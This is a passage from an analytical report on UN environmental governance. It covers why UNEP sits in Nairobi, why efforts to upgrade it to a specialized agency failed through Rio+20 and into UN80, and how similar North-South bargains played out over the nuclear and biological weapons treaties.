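Konrad von Moltke, a scholar of environmental policy, suggested that putting UNEP in Nairobi was a convenient way to sideline it, because the city was far from where governments made important decisions. Some rich countries did want a weak UNEP. British government papers released in 2002 describe a secret "Brussels group" of Britain, the United States, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, which tried to limit what the Stockholm conference could achieve. The Standard reports that the group worried about trade restrictions and wanted to stop UNEP from having a large budget.

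If these governments had also wanted to send UNEP somewhere remote, however, they could simply have voted for Nairobi. Instead, the United States asked for New York, and Britain was ready to propose London. The 30 abstentions could mean that some governments were content with the result, but governments that expected to lose also had good reason to abstain. UNEP may have been easier to ignore in Nairobi, but that is not evidence that anyone put it there for that reason.

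Maria Ivanova's explanation is simpler and has the best support. In her account, Kenya ran a good campaign and won an open political vote in a body where developing countries had the majority. Odero-Jowi had openly asked for a political decision, the G77 voted together, and the rich countries had no veto. Not every delegate voted as he liked, as Tunisia's position shows, but her account explains the 93 votes without a hidden bargain or plot.

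### Has the location held UNEP back?

Ivanova writes in a later policy brief that in UNEP's first decades, distance hampered its contact with New York, Geneva and the capitals of its main donors, but that UNEP has largely overcome the problem. Video calls have made it much easier to attend a meeting from Nairobi, though not to have the informal conversations that follow.

The shortage of embassies in Nairobi has lasted longer. A Committee of Permanent Representatives, made up mostly of ambassadors, oversees UNEP's work between meetings of its Environment Assembly. Hunte found that the number of states accredited to this committee rose from 95 in 2012 to 149 in 2024, but only 94 had a mission in the city, and 44 UN members had not asked for accreditation. The 94 missions are many more than the 55 Kenya advertised in 1972, but they represent slightly less than half of today's UN membership.

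The absent governments include those of many developing countries, for which a headquarters in the South can be harder to reach than one in the North. A small Caribbean or Pacific country almost always has a mission in New York, where its diplomats can attend a dozen bodies, but it may have no reason besides UNEP to keep one in Kenya. Flying delegates in is expensive, and Ivanova mentions that poor air connections within Africa and restrictive immigration rules make it hard for people from developing countries to attend.

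It is unclear whether UNEP would have coordinated the UN's environmental work successfully even from Geneva, because it would still have had little money and no authority over other agencies or the treaty conferences. The Commission on Sustainable Development met in New York, within walking distance of the UN's main bodies, but still could not make them follow its advice. Being in Nairobi probably made UNEP's already weak mandate somewhat weaker.

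Recruitment is harder to judge because there is little evidence on how many candidates refuse a job in Nairobi. Ivanova says that security problems and corruption have made the city less attractive to UN staff, and she expects location to remain a core factor in recruitment. UNEP's managers told Hunte they were satisfied overall with UNON's services but wanted improvements in personnel management, procurement and relations with the host country. Some of the frustration comes from the rules of the UN Secretariat, which UNEP would have to follow in any city because it is part of the Secretariat. Staff who run projects often find these rules too slow.

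The Nairobi headquarters has given the South less influence over UNEP than Odero-Jowi might have hoped. It brought developing countries' ambassadors closer to the secretariat, but donors still decided how much to pay and, increasingly, what to fund. It also did not guarantee Southern leadership. Most of UNEP's seven executive directors between 1972 and 2025 came from Europe or Canada. The exceptions were Mostafa Tolba of Egypt and, arguably, Achim Steiner, who is both German and Brazilian.

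Kenya has gained a great deal from hosting the UN. It gave 100 acres of land for UNEP in 1972 and another 40 for UN-Habitat in 1975, and the complex became one of the UN's largest. In July 2025 more than 6,000 UN staff worked in Kenya, over 5,000 of them in the complex. The UN is spending nearly $340 million on construction there, the Secretariat's largest investment in Africa apart from peacekeeping. Most of the money, $265.6 million, is for conference facilities, which are due to open in 2030 and will raise capacity from 2,000 to 9,000 people.

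These figures overstate what UNEP itself brought to Kenya. Many of the staff work on emergencies in Somalia and Sudan or run regional programmes, and some would probably have been in Nairobi anyway. Ivanova credits the UN's presence with helping make Kenya the region's largest humanitarian hub and a more influential country. She also describes rising prices, heavy traffic and air pollution as side effects of the city's rapid growth. The jobs and building contracts have mostly stayed in Kenya, and the rest of Africa has gained mainly prestige, although Liberia's delegate had expected developing countries generally to benefit.

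### Ministers or ambassadors?

A dispute in 1997 showed why UNEP's location mattered to diplomats as well as to Kenya. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a small committee of ministers and senior officials to oversee UNEP. Until then, the ambassadors in Nairobi had done much of this oversight between sessions of the Governing Council. The Council's February meeting broke up in disarray, and some governments blamed the G77.

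Eileen Claussen, who led the American delegation, said that UNEP had lost its focus and that its work plan was "disjointed" and lacking in "clear priorities". UNEP's executive director, Elizabeth Dowdeswell, replied that its critics were condemning it to a slow death by underfunding it. UNEP's budget had fallen from $160 million in 1991–92 to $62.5 million in 1996–97, according to the G-77's *Third World countries cry foul over UNEP*. Both complaints may have been justified. Donors gave less because they had lost confidence in UNEP, and an organization that loses more than half its budget will struggle to regain their confidence.

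Ministers and ambassadors each had advantages in overseeing UNEP. Ministers had more authority at home and could persuade their governments to act on what they agreed in Nairobi, but they would stay for only a few days. Ambassadors were there all year and could question the secretariat about its budget, although many were not environmental specialists and also had to follow Kenya's politics and trade. A poor country with an embassy in Nairobi could oversee UNEP through its ambassador at very little cost. Sending a minister cost more, and the country might not have a seat on a small committee anyway.

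When the Council met again in April, it created a committee of 36 ministers and senior officials, elected for two years. The committee would meet in Nairobi at least once a year, recommend policies and reforms to the Council, and advise the executive director. The ambassadors kept their own committee, which would meet four times a year and review how UNEP carried out the Council's decisions on its budget, administration and programme.

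The South did not lose outright, but it resented how the deal came about. Sid Ali Ketrandji, the Algerian ambassador who chaired the G77 in Nairobi, called the proposal "take-or-leave-it" and said developed countries gave the impression of using their money to impose their views. The G77's complaint was partly self-interested, since it came from the ambassadors whose own role was in question. It also did little for developing countries without an embassy in Nairobi, which either arrangement could leave out.

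The extent of the ambassadors' powers is still unsettled. The Environment Assembly, which replaced the Governing Council, meets for only one week every two years and has little time for management. Hunte read a 2024 secretariat note on the ambassadors' powers as treating their decisions as proposals for the Assembly to adopt. He found their committee's procedures cumbersome and recommended that the Assembly clarify the committee's role by the Assembly's eighth session at the latest. Unless it does, UNEP's managers will have more freedom between sessions than the ambassadors would like.

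### Why reform seemed to threaten the seat

The 1972 resolution settled where UNEP's secretariat would be based, but not where an organization that replaced UNEP would be. Members of a World Environment Organization would have to agree on a new treaty and choose a headquarters, which could reopen the contest Kenya won. The arguments for Geneva would be familiar, and countries that expected to provide most of the funding would have considerable influence.

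Proposals to merge UNEP with the environmental treaty secretariats made the question of location harder to settle. The climate secretariat is in Bonn, the biodiversity secretariat is in Montreal, and the secretariats for endangered species and hazardous chemicals are in Geneva. A merged organization would have to move these staff to Nairobi, leave them where they were, or move everyone somewhere else. Even if Nairobi remained the official headquarters, most of the important work might be done in Europe.

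The main supporters of reform showed little sign of wanting to move UNEP out of Kenya. The EU's plan for a UNEO would have kept it in Nairobi, and African governments came to support an agency on that condition. But Nairobi could also lose the headquarters gradually, without any decision to move it, if managers placed new posts in Paris or Geneva to be near donors and partner organizations.

Governments addressed this danger at Rio+20 in 2012. In the summit's final document, which the General Assembly endorsed, they called for UNEP to "progressively consolidate headquarters functions in Nairobi" and to strengthen its regional presence. Because the official plan for strengthening UNEP now included consolidation in Nairobi, a government could no longer easily present a move away from the city as part of making UNEP stronger. This removed one reason for African countries to fear reform. But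 the document set no deadline or target for the number of posts, and it did not define "headquarters functions".

Hunte's 2025 review found that the directors of all eight UNEP divisions had their posts in Nairobi, along with 53 percent of the staff. Not all of the other 47 percent reflect a failure to consolidate, since someone who advises Asian governments from Bangkok is part of the regional presence that the same document asked for. The Climate Change Division's distribution is harder to justify. More than half of its staff, who work on UNEP's best-known subject, were outside Kenya, with 31 percent in Paris, 13 percent in Geneva and 7 percent in Bangkok.

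UNEP's managers defended the offices outside Nairobi as effective and useful for relations with donors. Hunte accepted that they had given a reason but wanted an analysis of whether so many posts needed to be away from headquarters. He was right to ask. An office near donors may well raise money, but the same argument could justify moving almost any post to Europe. It is also the American argument from 1972, that the secretariat should be close to the institutions and governments it depends on.

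### Nairobi as the cheaper city

The UN's shortage of money began to work in Nairobi's favour in 2025. UN80, the reform and cost-cutting initiative that Secretary-General António Guterres launched that March, includes proposals to merge UN bodies and plans to move staff to cheaper cities. *Nature and the Environment* (2026), an opinion article from Inter Press Service, reports that by September 2026 the UN aimed to cut spending by roughly 20 percent and had decided to move staff from New York and Geneva to places such as Nairobi and Bonn.

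UNON reports that UNICEF, the UN Population Fund and UN Women have moved some of their global operations to Nairobi. In 1972, opponents of basing UNEP in Nairobi complained about its cost and lack of facilities, and the cost estimate for Nairobi was almost twice Geneva's. Nairobi is now attractive because it costs less and because the UN has spent fifty years building the offices and services that Odero-Jowi said it had a responsibility to provide.

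The moves should make Nairobi a better place to coordinate from, since UNEP will have more UN colleagues nearby and governments may have more reason to keep a mission there. They do not give the South much more control, because all three organizations have kept their headquarters in New York, where their executive boards meet. Saving money does not always favour Nairobi over Europe, since Bonn is also on the list of cheaper cities and already hosts the climate secretariat.

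## Who stopped the upgrade of UNEP?

By 2012 African governments and the EU, together about 80 of the UN's 193 members, wanted UNEP to become a specialized agency based in Nairobi. The United States, Canada and Japan opposed the upgrade, and a reporter at the Rio+20 summit said Brazil, India and China did too. Governments were negotiating by consensus, so any one of the largest countries could probably have stopped the upgrade.

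This line-up was fairly new. Over the previous fifteen years, the campaign for a new organization had been mainly European, most of the G77 had been opposed or undecided, and Brazil had endorsed one of the more ambitious plans.

### From New York to Cartagena

Brazil, Germany, Singapore and South Africa jointly proposed an umbrella organization in June 1997, at a UN special session in New York on progress since the 1992 Rio conference. The sponsors came from both North and South, but they said little about the organization's powers or budget. The session adopted a programme for carrying out Agenda 21 but did not create the organization.

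Two of the sponsors later took opposite sides, with South Africa supporting a specialized agency in 2012 and Brazil opposing it. Brazil's position changed less than this suggests, because by 2009 it wanted an organization that covered development as well as the environment, which an upgraded UNEP would not have done.

After the special session, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked UNEP's new head, the former German environment minister Klaus Töpfer, to lead a task force on reform. The task force led to two modest additions: a regular forum of environment ministers and the Environment Management Group, in which UN bodies coordinate their environmental work.

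UNEP's Governing Council began a more serious round of reform talks in February 2001, when it set up a group of ministers. Chee and Khor wrote their paper for this round. Most governments taking part did not want a new organization. The ministers finished in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 2002. They agreed on a stronger ministerial forum, closer cooperation among treaties and the voluntary scale of payments to UNEP. They also agreed to prepare a plan for technology support and training in developing countries, which governments adopted in 2005 as the Bali Strategic Plan.

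UNEP's legal status stayed the same. The ministers could not even agree to open the Governing Council to all UN members, and the Johannesburg summit later that year passed this "important but complex issue" to the General Assembly. Governments took another ten years to settle it.

### The argument over a scientific panel

In 2004 governments disagreed about a much smaller reform. UNEP had suggested a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess environmental change as a whole. Governments would nominate its members, who would include social scientists and many experts from developing countries.

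Of the 59 governments that replied, 26 favoured a panel, six thought one could be useful and 19 were opposed, Masood reported for the news site SciDev.Net. The EU was the strongest supporter. The critics included the United States, Japan, Russia, Argentina, Brazil, China and India. Washington said the panel would politicize science and its findings would be "meaningless". Developing countries that opposed the panel wanted UNEP to help them build their own science and get unrestricted access to environmental data. An Indian official complained that countries did not want "yet another new body" and said governments should either change UNEP completely or learn to live with it.

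The critics included five of the six countries that reportedly opposed the agency in 2012. A scientific panel could not have withheld aid, blocked imports or moved UNEP out of Nairobi, so those familiar Southern fears explain only part of the resistance. Some governments may have worried that agreeing on the science would lead to shared obligations, but many objections were practical, such as who would pay and which sciences to include. Governments have since accepted panels on narrower subjects, including biodiversity in 2012 and, more recently, chemicals and waste.

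### France's campaign and the General Assembly talks

At the 2005 World Summit, heads of government agreed to "explore the possibility of a more coherent institutional framework" for the UN's environmental work. The wording did not commit them to creating a new organization, but it allowed supporters to keep asking for one. The General Assembly began informal consultations in early 2006, chaired by the Swiss and Mexican ambassadors.

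French president Jacques Chirac tried to speed things up with a conference in Paris in February 2007. Forty-six countries, including France, backed its call for a UNEO. The United States, China, India and Russia did not. The list included developing countries such as Morocco, Senegal and Ecuador, but the campaign depended heavily on Chirac, who left office that May. By November 2008 neither his successor's government nor the EU as a whole was pushing hard, according to Swart (2008), in *Will a Resolution to Strengthen Environmental Activities?*

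The UN's *Environmental Governance*, a file on the consultations, contains the governments' written positions. In 2007 the EU wanted a UNEO based on UNEP, in Nairobi, with stable funding and the same standing as other specialized agencies. China supported a stronger UNEP but thought a UNEO needed "further in-depth study" because governments disagreed so much. It also objected to any deadline for grouping treaties, and said the treaties' biggest problem was that developing countries lacked the money and capacity to carry them out. Iran did not want a deadline for the talks.

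Some of the sceptics were rich countries. New Zealand liked the idea of grouping treaties but doubted that UNEP needed an institutional overhaul. Mexico, a developing country outside the G77, was more ambitious. Its environment ministry wrote that calls for UN bodies to coordinate had proved ineffective, and wanted UNEP to lead groups of related treaties.

In May 2008 the chairs circulated a draft resolution that put off the question of a new organization and proposed smaller steps. It would have doubled UNEP's funding from the UN regular budget and encouraged cooperation among related treaties. The G77 replied in June that the draft went beyond what leaders had agreed in 2005 and was an attempt to micromanage UNEP. The group supported a stronger UNEP, but it wanted new money, more on technology and a proper place for the Commission on Sustainable Development. It also suspected that closer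 cooperation among treaties might lead to a merger of their secretariats, which it said "would not be in the interest of developing countries".

This position is surprising because advocates of a merger had argued that poor countries would gain most from fewer meetings in fewer places. The G77's comments suggest that it was unconvinced because it feared cooperation would become a way to cut costs rather than to carry out the treaties better.

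Countries disagreed even about the location of the Environment Management Group's office. The EU wanted it to stay in Geneva, while the G77 complained that its staff were scattered and asked for consolidation in Nairobi. The chairs left the location out of the text because they feared that discussing one small office would start a much bigger argument about where to put the treaty secretariats "or even UNEP itself".

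The chairs' second draft, in July, was more cautious. It invited or encouraged treaty conferences to act, rather than urging them to as the first draft had. A section on "broader transformation" became one on further consultations. Switzerland had asked for universal membership of UNEP's Governing Council, but the draft did not include it.

On 30 October delegates went through the text line by line. One paragraph called for "sufficient, timely, predictable, new and additional resources". The United States wanted to keep only "sufficient", Japan wanted to delete "new and additional", the EU preferred "adequate funding", and the G77 wanted to keep every adjective and mention technology transfer. The American and G77 delegates proposed so many deletions that one observer suspected they preferred no resolution, although the G77 told Swart it hoped for one. The chairs cancelled the afternoon session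 because the G77's spokeswoman had no mandate to discuss the rest of the draft.

The chairs gave up in February 2009. They thought consensus was unlikely and expected that any text everyone could accept would be too weak to be useful, according to *Efforts to Reform International Environmental Governance Stall* (2009). Only the EU had wanted to keep up the momentum on a new organization. UNEP's Governing Council then handed the subject to another group of ministers, chaired by Kenya and Finland. In 2010 this group listed a specialized agency as one of five options, so the choice passed to the Rio+20 negotiators.

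### How the G77 split in May 2012

When African governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2011 to prepare for Rio+20, all of them wanted a stronger UNEP, but some opposed making it a specialized agency. Asian and Pacific governments, meeting in Seoul that month, had no common view on the question. By spring 2012, the African Group had decided in favour of a specialized agency.

The disagreement became public during two weeks of talks at UN headquarters in New York. The G77 was not ready to present a position on institutions, so other delegations discussed the subject on 27 April without its active participation. Kenya spoke anyway and joined the EU in supporting an upgrade. The United States strongly preferred to work with existing institutions.

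The G77 finally offered a common text on 3 May. It proposed a high-level political forum that would build on the Commission on Sustainable Development. It also proposed greater capacities for UNEP, but no change in its legal status. The next morning, several delegations welcomed the text as a useful contribution, while the EU found it not ambitious enough.

Later on 4 May, Kenya said on behalf of the African Group that the G77 had left out some of the African proposals, above all a specialized agency based in Nairobi. The G77 then withdrew its entire text, including the forum, and could no longer take a common position on the issue. Peru and many other countries asked for the text back, while Ethiopia, South Africa and Morocco sided with Kenya. Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that, as a compromise, the negotiators kept the withdrawn proposal in the draft and listed the countries that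 still supported it.

African countries made up about two-fifths of the G77, so the group could not plausibly claim to represent developing countries without them. Kenya had an obvious interest in hosting a more important organization in its capital. Other African governments probably supported the proposal partly because they also saw UNEP's headquarters as Africa's share of the UN system, and the proposal would have kept it in Nairobi permanently.

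Despite the split, Africans still worried about aid conditions and trade barriers. In a speech at the summit, Kenya's president, Mwai Kibaki, called for a UNEO and said green economic policies should come without either, according to Capital FM's *UNEP strengthened, but only just*.

### The last days in Rio

When delegates met again in Rio on 13 June, they soon agreed to open UNEP's Governing Council to every UN member. They could not agree on a smaller executive body to oversee UNEP between sessions, and the argument over agency status moved into informal talks. On 16 June Brazil, as host, took over the negotiations and produced a new draft of the whole document.

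Dutta (2012), in *Future compromised*, reported from Rio that the African side dropped its demand after strong opposition from the United States, Brazil, India, China and some other developing countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin named the opponents as "the US, Canada, Japan and others", so Dutta's article is the main evidence that Brazil, India and China opposed the upgrade. The article wrongly describes UNDP and UNICEF as specialized bodies of the kind the African side wanted, but its account of the opposition fits what the three governments had done before. All three had opposed the scientific panel, and China had been putting off a decision on a UNEO since 2007.

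If Dutta is right, Brazil, which was in charge of the final draft, also opposed the agency. That gave it an advantage, but it could impose a text on the EU and Africa only because they were not prepared to let the summit fail. When negotiators approved the document on 19 June, Congo, speaking for the African Union, and Kenya asked for at least the name "United Nations Environment Organization" (UNEO). The EU supported them but accepted the document as it stood. Norway hoped for a UNEO in later years.

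The United States refused even the change of name. According to Raman, it warned that reopening the issue would upset the whole agreement, because many countries had "swallowed things they did not want to swallow". The leaders of Kenya, Niger and France raised the UNEO again on the summit's first day, and Raman's *Rio+20* describes rumours that someone would try to reopen the text. Nobody did, and governments adopted the text on 22 June. The EU promised to keep working for a UNEO.

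Brazil and China each pledged $6 million to UNEP at the summit. The money was useful and supports their claim to have wanted a stronger UNEP. It also cost them less than turning UNEP into an agency might have, since a pledge creates no obligation to pay again.

### What UNEP got

The summit asked the General Assembly to strengthen and upgrade UNEP. All UN members would belong to its Governing Council. UNEP would receive more money from the UN regular budget, and governments would try to make its funding secure and stable. It would have a stronger role in coordinating the UN's environmental work and would help developing countries with training and access to technology. It would also consolidate its headquarters in Nairobi and involve outside groups more fully.

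The General Assembly approved these measures in December 2012, and in March 2013 it renamed the Governing Council the United Nations Environment Assembly. The new Assembly first met in June 2014.

Universal membership was the clearest gain. Just under 6,000 people from more than 170 countries, including 79 ministers, attended the Assembly's December 2025 session, according to the Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7*. The Assembly can also start negotiations on new treaties, as it did for plastic pollution in 2022, but it cannot adopt them itself. The financial gains were smaller, and UNEP still depends mainly on money tied to particular activities.

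For a poor country, this reform was in some respects better than an agency, because it provided a permanent seat without requiring the country to ratify a treaty or accept a fixed contribution. But the reform also weakened the case for creating an agency, because supporters could no longer argue that most countries were excluded from UNEP's decisions.

### Which explanation fits best?

Southern distrust explains the earlier rounds better than the last one. In 2001 most governments in the UNEP talks opposed a new organization, and in 2008 the G77 was suspicious even of small steps. But in 2012 African governments led the campaign for an upgrade, although many of them depended heavily on aid. If fear of aid conditions had been decisive, they should have been among the firmest opponents. Brazil, India and China depended much less on aid, and had more reason to worry about limits on their growing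 industries or paying a larger share of the costs.

American opposition was more consistent. The United States resisted the scientific panel, higher spending and the UNEO, and under consensus decision-making its refusal was probably enough to stop an agency. It is harder to show that its refusal was necessary, because even if the United States had changed its position in 2012, supporters would still have had to persuade Brazil, India, China and Japan.

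A small group of states could not convert UNEP on its own, because UNEP belonged to the General Assembly. Supporters of the upgrade could have tried to found a separate organization, as 75 countries did in January 2009 when they founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in Bonn without waiting for the United States or China. But a new organization would have competed with UNEP for money and attention, and Kenya, UNEP's host, had no reason to want that.

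Supporters of the upgrade could also have sought a vote in the General Assembly, like the one that gave Kenya the headquarters in 1972. But in 2012 the EU and Africa together were about 16 votes short of a majority of all members, and UN budget decisions normally need two-thirds of those voting. Even if the vote had succeeded, several of the world's largest economies might have declined to join the new agency.

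Treaty secretariats and UN agencies had their own reason to resist, because a strong environmental body might take over some of their work. The chairs of the 2006–2008 talks told Swart that the less powerful treaty bodies were more willing to cooperate, while the established ones tended to say, "What is mine is mine and as to yours, we can negotiate." UN agencies were similarly possessive about their subjects. These interests probably helped weaken the plans to group treaties together. They explain less about 2012, because turning UNEP into an agency would have left the treaties independent, and secretariats have no vote.

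The political scientist Marjanneke Vijge, in *The promise of new institutionalism* (2013), looked for an explanation in theories of how institutions develop, including the idea that existing arrangements are hard to replace because people have adapted to them. Each round of talks on UNEP also produced a small improvement, such as the ministerial forum or the voluntary scale, which made a larger change seem less urgent. But inertia cannot be the whole explanation, because governments did reorganize other parts of the UN, for example by merging four bodies to create UN Women in 2010. Inertia mattered for UNEP because powerful governments were content with it as it was.

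The most likely explanation is therefore that the United States and several large developing countries did not want an agency, each partly for its own reasons, and that the consensus rule allowed them to prevent it. Public statements cannot show how much each reason counted, since diplomats choose the arguments that sound best. Other evidence could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would strengthen it |
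|---|---|
| Southern distrust | Instructions from Brasília, New Delhi and Beijing that worry about aid conditions, trade barriers or neglect of development more than about cost |
| US opposition | Signs that Brazil, India and China would have accepted an agency if Washington had |
| Interests of secretariats and agencies | Letters or meeting notes in which their staff persuaded governments to oppose the upgrade |
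| Institutional inertia | Governments that privately favoured an agency but thought the change too much trouble |

Some of this evidence may appear in the early 2030s, when British government files from 2012 are due to open. The files could show what other delegations told the EU in private, as the British papers from 1972 did for the preparations for the Stockholm conference.

### The Nairobi resolution of 2025

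A dispute at the Environment Assembly in December 2025 is a rough test of the American explanation, because the United States had announced it was stepping back from negotiations on all resolutions and decisions. It was also the only member not to support the ministers' declaration, according to Dialogue Earth's *How the Global South tried to steer the recent UN Environment Assembly* (2026). In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 31 UN bodies but remained a member of UNEP.

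The other large opponents from 2012 now sounded friendlier to UNEP. Brazil, speaking for the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), called for strengthening it, as did the African Group and the Latin American and Caribbean Group. All three groups also wanted the Assembly to acknowledge common but differentiated responsibilities. The African Group complained that the phrase "mutually agreed terms" in texts on technology transfer weakened commitments in other treaties.

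One draft resolution would have invited governments to consider putting the secretariats of future environmental treaties in Nairobi and holding the treaties' meetings there. This was much less than making UNEP a specialized agency, since governments could have ignored the invitation and no existing secretariat would have moved. Delegates from developing countries strongly supported the draft, but it disappeared from the agenda on 10 December without an official explanation, according to Down To Earth's *UN Environmental Assembly drops resolution on strengthening UNEP Nairobi headquarters* (2025). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) says the draft proved too contentious and that delegates might return to it at a later session.

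A modest proposal for Nairobi failed even though the United States had withdrawn from the negotiations. This does not show that an agency would have failed in 2012 without American opposition, because the two proposals threatened different interests. Cities that already host treaty secretariats, such as Geneva and Bonn, could expect to compete for new ones. A plastics treaty would need a secretariat if governments concluded it. A country could therefore support UNEP in general and still dislike this resolution.

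The Assembly agreed on a strategy for 2026–2029 and a two-year budget of $1.1 billion, up from $869 million. A lawyer who followed the talks told Dialogue Earth that countries dependent on fossil fuels accepted the strategy only after UNEP dropped its recognition of the links between human rights, gender and the environment. This is a drawback of universal membership and consensus, since every government now has a seat and can hold up decisions on UNEP's work.

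### What UN80 may change

Secretary-General Guterres reopened the question of structure through UN80. In his plan, he noted that environmental responsibilities were "dispersed across UN entities" and promised an assessment, followed by proposals on "possible structural changes and programme realignments" (quoted in Dodds 2026, *UN 80 Initiative. Work Package # 27. Environment*). The heads of UNEP and the climate secretariat lead this work, and about 20 UN bodies take part. The participants know the system well, but their own organizations have a stake in the arrangements they are assessing.

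UN80 had not produced a plan for a new environmental organization by mid-2026. In a progress note of 27 April, the UN (2026) reported only that early findings pointed to fragmentation and opportunities for better coordination. IISD's *UN80 update addresses efforts to reform environmental governance* reports that the UN80 team repeated these findings at the June climate talks in Bonn and had yet to release its final report.

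According to IISD's *UN explores transformative change to tackle environmental challenges*, the UN has also asked governments how to raise the Environment Assembly's standing, how the treaties could deal with fragmentation, and whether any structures should change. These are largely the questions the General Assembly failed to settle in 2008.

Outside experts have gone further. Stakeholder Forum's *SDG 2030 Series Report No 5 Clustering MEAs* (2025) proposes grouping the environmental treaties into three clusters, one of which would include both the climate and ozone conventions. It also proposes bringing back a global forum of environment ministers to deal with issues that cut across the clusters.

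Guterres cannot carry out such a plan alone. The UN (2025) stated that its UN80 action plan was not a policy proposal and that implementation would depend on guidance from member states. The parties to each treaty would have to approve any merger of secretariats. African governments could gain if the UN moved more environmental work to Nairobi. But the G77 objected in 2008 to cooperation among treaties that looked like a way to save money, and saving money is one of UN80's declared aims.

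## Do the same disputes arise over weapons, pandemics and global emergencies?

Developing countries have made similar demands in negotiations unrelated to UNEP. Other governments wanted them to renounce nuclear and biological weapons, share samples of dangerous viruses, and let the UN Secretary-General organize the response to worldwide emergencies. Developing countries asked for technology, medicines and money in return. The difficulty of these talks suggests that their suspicions were not only about Nairobi or environmental standards.

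In arms control, developing countries mostly coordinate through the Non-Aligned Movement, which began during the Cold War, rather than through the G77. The two groups have largely the same members.

### The nuclear bargain

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article VI requires members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

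The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and India and Brazil abstained. India objected that the treaty restrained countries without nuclear weapons while five others kept theirs, and it has never joined. Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have not joined either, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Almost every other country is a member.

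Security probably mattered more to this success than the offer of technology did. A country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours do the same, and the United States and the Soviet Union both pressed their allies to join. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its bombs, and Argentina and Brazil joined later in the decade after ending their nuclear rivalry. None of the three needed a new offer of technology to join, although membership made it easier to buy from foreign suppliers.

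The most visible benefit for developing countries is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice in about 150 countries and territories. Much of the work is in medicine, farming and water. For example, the programme can help train staff for a radiotherapy clinic, and in the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly by releasing sterilized males. It does not supply nuclear power stations, which countries still have to buy.

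Inspections have more secure funding than technical cooperation. Members pay for inspections through assessed contributions, with a long-standing discount for poorer countries, while technical cooperation relies mainly on a voluntary fund. The agency suggests how much each member should pay into the fund, based on the UN scale, and recipients pay 5 percent of the cost of their national programmes. In the early 2020s the fund's target was around €90 million a year, while inspections cost the regular budget roughly €150 million. Governments have usually paid most of the target, but the G77 has long wanted the money to be "sufficient, assured and predictable", much as it did for UNEP.

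The programme is also a weak reward for renouncing weapons, because it is open to every IAEA member. Pakistan has received considerable help even though it stayed out of the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

The larger dispute is over exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for selling nuclear equipment and is especially cautious about technology for enriching uranium. Many developing countries complained that a club of exporters was restricting their inalienable right under the treaty to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

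The suppliers had good reason to be careful. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while a member of the NPT. But the suppliers weakened their case in 2008 when they exempted India from their main restriction at American urging. India could now buy foreign reactors and uranium without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Countries that had accepted the ban and the inspections could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so.

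Developing countries make a similar complaint about disarmament. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to accept an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil has refused, partly because the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments on disarmament under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, countries outside the developing world blocked agreement at two recent conferences to review the treaty. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the final text in 2015 over plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia rejected it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant its forces had occupied.

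### Biological weapons and export controls

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has fairer terms than the NPT, because no member may keep the weapons. Article X promises "the fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, in nearly the same words as the NPT. It adds that members should avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. But Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and equipment for peaceful work, such as a fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines, can often be used to make weapons too.

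Each exporting country decides for itself how to reconcile the two articles. Since the early 1990s many have coordinated their decisions through the Australia Group, an informal body that began with chemical exports in 1985. Its members require licences for listed germs and equipment, including fermenters of 20 litres or more. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others have argued that such controls discriminate against countries that have joined the same treaty. Australia Group members reply that requiring a licence does not amount to a ban, and that Article III obliges them to check exports.

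Countries concluded the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, despite a similar dispute. In 1992, to help conclude the treaty, the Australia Group promised to review its export controls, with the aim of removing them for treaty members that fully complied. The group still maintains its control lists, so critics regard this as another promise that rich countries failed to keep. India was among the critics for years but joined the group in 2018, evidently because it found it more useful to help set the controls.

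The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to add them, and in the spring of 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them. A new organization would have investigated suspected violations and promoted the cooperation promised in Article X. In a familiar exchange, developing countries would have accepted more scrutiny and gained an institution through which to pursue their claims to technology.

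In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and companies' secrets. American officials also worried that it would weaken export controls. That September, The New York Times revealed secret American research on defences against germ weapons. Some of this research was close to the limits of the convention, and inspections might have exposed it. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the conference reviewing the convention adjourned for a year.

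The United States blocked the protocol mainly for its own reasons. But the protocol might have failed anyway, because negotiators had not settled the argument over export controls, and China, Iran and Pakistan also had objections. Once the United States had rejected it, the other critics did not have to say whether they would accept the compromise.

The convention still has only a handful of staff. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it, covering verification and Article X. They also decided to develop two mechanisms, one to support cooperation and assistance under Article X and one to review new science. The group nearly agreed on both in December 2024 but ended the session without a decision. In September 2025 US president Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, a considerable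 change of tone from 2001.

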